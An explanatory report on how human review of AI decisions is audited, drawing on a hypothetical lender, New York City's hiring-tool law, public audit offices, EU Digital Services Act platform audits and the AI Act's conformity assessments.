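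Some changes have no obvious date, such as officers gradually losing interest. To detect these, the lender could seed 20 errors a month. At a catch rate of 40%, officers would find eight on average, and the auditor could set an alarm for three or fewer. If decisions are independent, a false alarm would occur in about 2% of months. If the true catch rate fell to 20%, the alarm would go off in 41% of months, giving the lender about an 80% chance of noticing within three months. The 240 extra errors a year would raise the share of wrong recommendations from 5% to about 7%.

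Somebody also has to tell readers when the audit opinion has lapsed. A lender that learns its supplier has replaced the model has little reason to remove a favourable report from its website. The contract could require the lender to notify the auditor within a week of any event on the list, and allow the auditor to mark the opinion as lapsed on a public page. The lender would need the same promise from its supplier, because otherwise it might not know that the model had changed.

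## What legally required audits of AI have found

The lender and its auditor are invented, but some real organisations already have to commission audits of AI. New York City has required them for hiring tools since July 2023, and the first EU audits of the largest online platforms were published at the end of 2024. In both cases, people often review the software's output before it affects anyone, so auditors had a chance to examine that review.

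### Hiring tools in New York City

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* applies to automated employment decision tools, meaning software that scores, classifies or recommends candidates for a job or promotion. Each year, an employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias by sex, race and ethnicity. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

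New York City's AI hiring law covers a tool only if it is used to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that the city's rules recognise three such cases: the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion people had reached by other means.

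An employer can argue that none of the three applies if its recruiters read the score alongside a CV and it says that both count equally. It then needs no audit or notice. Human review thus becomes a reason not to audit, whereas under the European Commission's draft guidelines on the AI Act, it does not affect whether a system is high-risk.

The hiring experiment by Wilson and colleagues showed that scores can influence people's choices very strongly, even when they are free to choose anyone. An auditor could measure this influence by showing recruiters the same applications with different scores and seeing how far their choices moved. Local Law 144 does not require an employer to run such a test before deciding that it is exempt. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) describes employers' discretion over this decision as "unfettered", and cites a count of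 only 19 published audits in the law's first six months.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. An outsider can't tell whether an employer with no published audit is breaking the law, doesn't use an automated hiring tool, or has decided that the law doesn't cover its tool because recruiters have discretion.

The audits that employers did publish may not be typical either. According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, most showed results that passed the rule-of-thumb test US regulators use for bias. The researchers suspected that employers with worse results kept them private, since a lawyer might consider breaking Local Law 144 less risky than publishing evidence for a discrimination lawsuit.

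Even a complete set of audits could reveal little about recruiters' decisions. The main measure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Suppose a tool puts forward 40 of 100 men and 36 of 100 women, which gives an impact ratio of 0.9. If recruiters then interview 20 of those men and 12 of those women, the ratio for the whole process is 0.6, but an audit of the tool's output would still show 0.9.

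The city's rules specify which figures to report and usually require historical data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules let the auditor decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An auditor may interview recruiters or watch them work, but can also calculate the required ratios without any contact with recruiters.

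In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported on how New York City had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. According to DLA Piper, the department had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

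The department also relied on complaints, and three-quarters of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's helpline never reached the department. Complaints are a poor way to find employers who wrongly consider themselves exempt, because a rejected candidate who got no notice has little reason to suspect a tool was involved. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. A demonstration could at least show an inspector what a recruiter sees beside the score.

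### Public auditors and government algorithms

The Comptroller also examined AI use at four New York State agencies, including the prison service and the Department of Motor Vehicles, in a 2025 audit. Government Technology reports that the agencies used AI for work such as monitoring prisoners' phone calls, and that safeguards had not kept pace with this use.

BABL AI's *DiNapoli Audit Warns of Gaps in AI Oversight Across New York State* reports that none of the four state agencies audited had regularly checked its AI systems for accuracy, bias or reliability. Some staff had learned to use the tools, but none had training on risks such as algorithmic bias. Only the Department of Motor Vehicles had its own oversight policies, and it exempted its facial recognition system from them. An agency that has never measured its AI's accuracy doesn't know how many errors reach its staff, so it can't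 know what share of them the staff catch.

The most recent of these audits followed up on the Comptroller's 2023 recommendations to New York City. City & State (2026) reported in August that the city still relied on its agencies to report their own AI tools. The city's technology office replied that its latest annual list contained a record number of tools. A longer list helps an auditor decide where to look, but it is not evidence that anyone checks the tools' output.

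In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit looked more closely at individual systems, testing nine algorithms that Dutch public bodies used, and found that only three met all its basic requirements. In 2024 it counted 433 AI systems at 70 organisations and found that the organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half. Without a risk assessment, an organisation may never have decided which errors its reviewers are supposed to catch.

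Public auditors have an advantage over the lender's auditor because the agency under audit can't replace them with a firm it prefers. So far, though, they have mainly found missing rules, training and risk assessments. When a control is missing, an auditor can't test how it operates or what effect it has.

### Yearly audits of the largest platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) applies its strictest rules to online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each must pay for an independent audit every year and publish the report. Auditors must reach reasonable assurance, which the European Commission defines the same way accountants do.

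For each legal duty, the auditor's conclusion is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". These labels replace accountants' usual four forms of opinion, although auditors also withhold a conclusion when they think they lack evidence. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. Google (2025) objects that a documentation problem alone can cause this.

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares 23 reports from the second round of audits. KPMG audits some of the platforms itself, so it is not a neutral observer. Across all duties, 79% of conclusions were positive, 15% were positive with comments and 6% were negative, but 19 of the 23 services received a negative overall opinion.

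X, formerly Twitter, received a negative overall opinion without a single negative conclusion. Its auditor, the accountancy firm BDO, could not reach conclusions on ten provisions that the European Commission was investigating, and treated this as grounds for a negative opinion. For Facebook and Instagram, the same kind of gap led to no overall opinion. The Commission had hoped that the reports would help the public compare platforms, but doing so requires comparing the conclusions on each duty rather than the overall opinions.

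### A duty to involve a person

Platforms use software to remove posts and suspend accounts, and users can complain about these decisions. Article 20(6) of the DSA requires platforms to decide the complaints "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff" and not by software alone. Like the loan officer, the reviewer is usually judging a decision that software or another person has already made.

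BDO's *X’s Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025) describes how the firm tested this duty for the ten months to June 2025. BDO first asked X and learned that qualified staff supervised the decisions. It then inspected records from the complaint system, established that a qualified staff member had taken each decision, and reached a positive conclusion.

In financial controls terms, this is inquiry followed by inspection. The published procedure does not include watching reviewers work or deciding any complaints again. BDO allowed no errors on this duty, so a single fully automated decision among the records should have counted as a problem. But the strength of the test depends on how many records BDO examined, which the published account does not include. If 5% of a platform's decisions were fully automated, a random sample of 25 would contain none 28% of the time.

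Like the loan officers' signatures, the records could look the same whether or not the reviewer worked carefully. Article 20(6) may not require a person to decide each case, because one qualified person could "supervise" software that handles thousands of complaints. BDO found that a person took each decision, which is more than the weakest reading of the law requires. This finding supports a claim that the control operated, but it doesn't show how often reviewers reversed a wrong decision.

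Other platforms did just as well. KPMG's chart shows that about 90% of conclusions on Article 20(6) were positive and the rest were positive with comments, the best result for any duty in Article 20. The worst result was for Article 20(5), which requires platforms to tell users the outcome without undue delay. On that duty, 24% of conclusions were negative.

Platforms may really be better at involving people than at replying promptly. But auditors can also detect a late reply more easily than a careless review, because the reply's date contradicts the platform's claim, while the record of a careless review looks the same as that of a careful one.

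HateAid (2025), a group that campaigns against online abuse, reached a different conclusion from outside the platforms. It found that X and TikTok processed reports in such uniform times that they were probably automating many decisions without the disclosure the law requires. This does not directly contradict BDO's finding, because HateAid looked at content moderation in general, not only complaints. Uniform times could also result from a queue that releases decisions in batches. An auditor with access to the logs could settle the question by comparing when reviewers opened and closed each case.

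Article 14 of the DSA requires a platform's terms and conditions to include information about how it moderates content, including human review. X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, reported finding no such information in X's terms, although people did review reports that users submitted through the help centre (X, 2024). FTI said that this was not "a finding in itself" and suggested that X could be more transparent.

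FTI also found that X gave some accounts special treatment. For example, cases involving accounts with over 25,000 followers could go to specialists. FTI concluded that X had not shown enough evidence of objective enforcement, but still gave a positive conclusion with comments. Similarly, if the lender sent its wealthiest applicants to its best officers, an average catch rate would not show that difference in treatment.

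### What the auditors found easier to test

Auditors were more critical where a system had left clear evidence. Apple's *Independent Audit on the App Store* (2025) records that for three months in 2024 the company failed to send confirmations to people who had reported illegal content. The auditor, EY, considered a failure material if a control worked for less than 95% of the period or if errors exceeded 5%. This failure lasted about a quarter of a year, and EY reached a negative conclusion. It also recommended a monthly check for failed emails.

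For Google Play, EY sampled users' notices about illegal content and read the correspondence and supporting documents, according to the report Google published. It concluded that the decisions were diligent, non-arbitrary and objective. This comes closer to examining a reviewer's judgement than checking for a name in a log, though an auditor who reads a decision along with the reasons for it can agree more easily than one who decides the case independently. EY also accepted that notices were handled on time because more than 80% took ten business days or less.

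Missing records limited an earlier audit. In its *2024 Google Ireland Limited DSA Audit Report* (2024), EY told YouTube to keep evidence of the date it decided on each notice. Without that date, nobody can work out how long a decision took or how long the person affected waited to hear about it.

Auditors took many of their standards from the platforms. Holznagel's main complaint in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) is that auditors often copied the text of the law as their criteria and added the company's own definitions. EY's agreement with Facebook's owner, Meta, ruled out opinions on how to interpret the law. In several reports, the auditors said they gave no assurance on the design, operation or monitoring of the platforms' algorithms. An audit that excludes the algorithm and checks the human reviewer only through records can't show how the two behave together.

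Solarova and Pecher (2026) compared how auditors tested three duties, including the limits on profiling children. They found that auditors took inconsistent approaches and used methods unsuited to AI systems that interact with people. A positive conclusion for one platform may therefore reflect a much easier test than the same conclusion for another.

### How X changed its auditor

In the first round of audits under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), X's auditor, FTI, was the only one to give negative conclusions on the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as threats to fundamental rights. X declined to follow FTI's recommendations and hired BDO for the second round. Of the 19 services with two rounds of reports, only X and AliExpress changed auditors (Albert, 2025, *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*).

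BDO belongs to an industry group that advises auditors not to give conclusions on many matters the Commission is investigating, because the Commission may have important evidence the auditor has not seen. Holznagel finds no legal basis for this advice. The group's argument is also weak in practice, because an auditor rarely knows everything a regulator knows, and FTI was able to report its findings while the Commission was still investigating.

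In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for breaching transparency duties, partly because of problems with its public archive of advertisements. The archive was one of the subjects on which BDO had reached no conclusion, so readers could not have learned from its audit whether X was complying there.

### Who assesses high-risk systems under the AI Act

The EU AI Act will require a conformity assessment before a high-risk system goes on the market. For most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, including hiring and credit scoring, the provider will assess its own system. The supplier of a lender's AI, for example, would check its own design and documentation, including the tools for human oversight under Article 14, and then declare that the system complies.

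Biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, are the main exception on that list. A provider that fully applies harmonised European standards can choose to assess its own system. Otherwise it needs a notified body, an outside assessor approved by a national authority. If police or immigration authorities will use the system, a public supervisory authority takes the notified body's place. The option to self-assess depends on standards that are not finished, including the one on human oversight.

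AI that is part of a product covered by existing EU safety law is assessed under that product's procedure. That procedure involves a notified body if the product law requires one, as it does for many medical devices.

None of these assessments has a public record yet. The EU postponed the duties for the listed uses to 2 December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028.

Even then, nobody outside the lender would have to test its officers, because the conformity assessment examines only the provider's system. A lender that uses AI to score individuals must carry out its own assessment of the effects on fundamental rights, including a description of how it will organise human oversight, but that description is at best evidence that the oversight exists.

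### The regimes compared

| Regime | What it covers | Who sets the criteria | Evidence about the people involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 | Hiring tools that outweigh or replace human judgement | The city sets the ratios; the employer decides whether it is covered | None required |
| DSA audits | The largest platforms and search engines | The law in broad terms, often with the platform's own definitions | Staff qualifications and decision records |
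| Public audit offices | Government bodies and their systems | The audit office | Training, policies and risk assessments |
| AI Act, assessment by the provider | Most listed high-risk uses, including credit scoring | The Act, with harmonised standards when they are ready | Design of the oversight tools, but not the deployer's staff |
| AI Act, assessment by a notified body | Some biometric systems and many regulated products | The same, together with product law where it applies | Mainly design and test results from the provider |

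The DSA is the only one of these regimes that has regularly required auditors to conclude whether people were taking part in particular decisions. The roughly two dozen companies it covers are also the furthest from the lender in scale, and they can afford a long audit every year. None of the regimes requires anyone to measure a catch rate.

### False comfort or useful practice

An audit that is too weak can be worse than none if it stops people from looking further. Mökander notes that safety audits can turn into box-ticking, which creates a false sense of security and makes accidents more likely. Albert fears that under the DSA, even a critical audit may encourage platforms to improve their paperwork instead of reducing harm. A user who learned that X had a positive result for human review of complaints might reasonably think that the reviewers correct the software's mistakes, but BDO did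 not test whether they do.

The opposing view is that auditors, companies and regulators have to learn by doing. The share of negative conclusions in DSA audits fell from 11% to 6% in a year, which KPMG sees as steady improvement. The drop is weak evidence of improvement because X's negative conclusions disappeared after it changed auditors, and four services joined in the second year.

Some other gains are easier to verify. Apple now knows that it has to monitor its emails, and the public knows that Facebook interprets dealing with a complaint "without undue delay" as doing so within 72 hours. The Comptroller could show that New York City had missed at least 16 potential problems only because employers had published the 32 audits. According to Diakopoulos, an audit gives others information to act on but does not guarantee that anyone will be held accountable.

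Both views can be right about different claims. Even a modest audit of deadlines, notices and published data finds failures and makes the next audit easier. But audits of human review have so far given readers more reassurance than evidence, because a platform can pass by showing that a qualified person was involved.

Auditors could run a better test using the records that platforms now keep. For a duty such as Article 20(6), an auditor could draw 300 rejected complaints at random and have qualified people decide them without seeing the platform's decisions. At three minutes each, that takes 15 hours, or 30 if two people decide every case. If they would have upheld 60 of the 300 complaints, about 20% of the platform's rejections are wrong, give or take five percentage points. The platform might still comply with Article 20(6), since a person decided every case. But Article 20(4) requires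 it to handle complaints diligently and without arbitrariness, and the auditor could use the error rate to judge whether it does.
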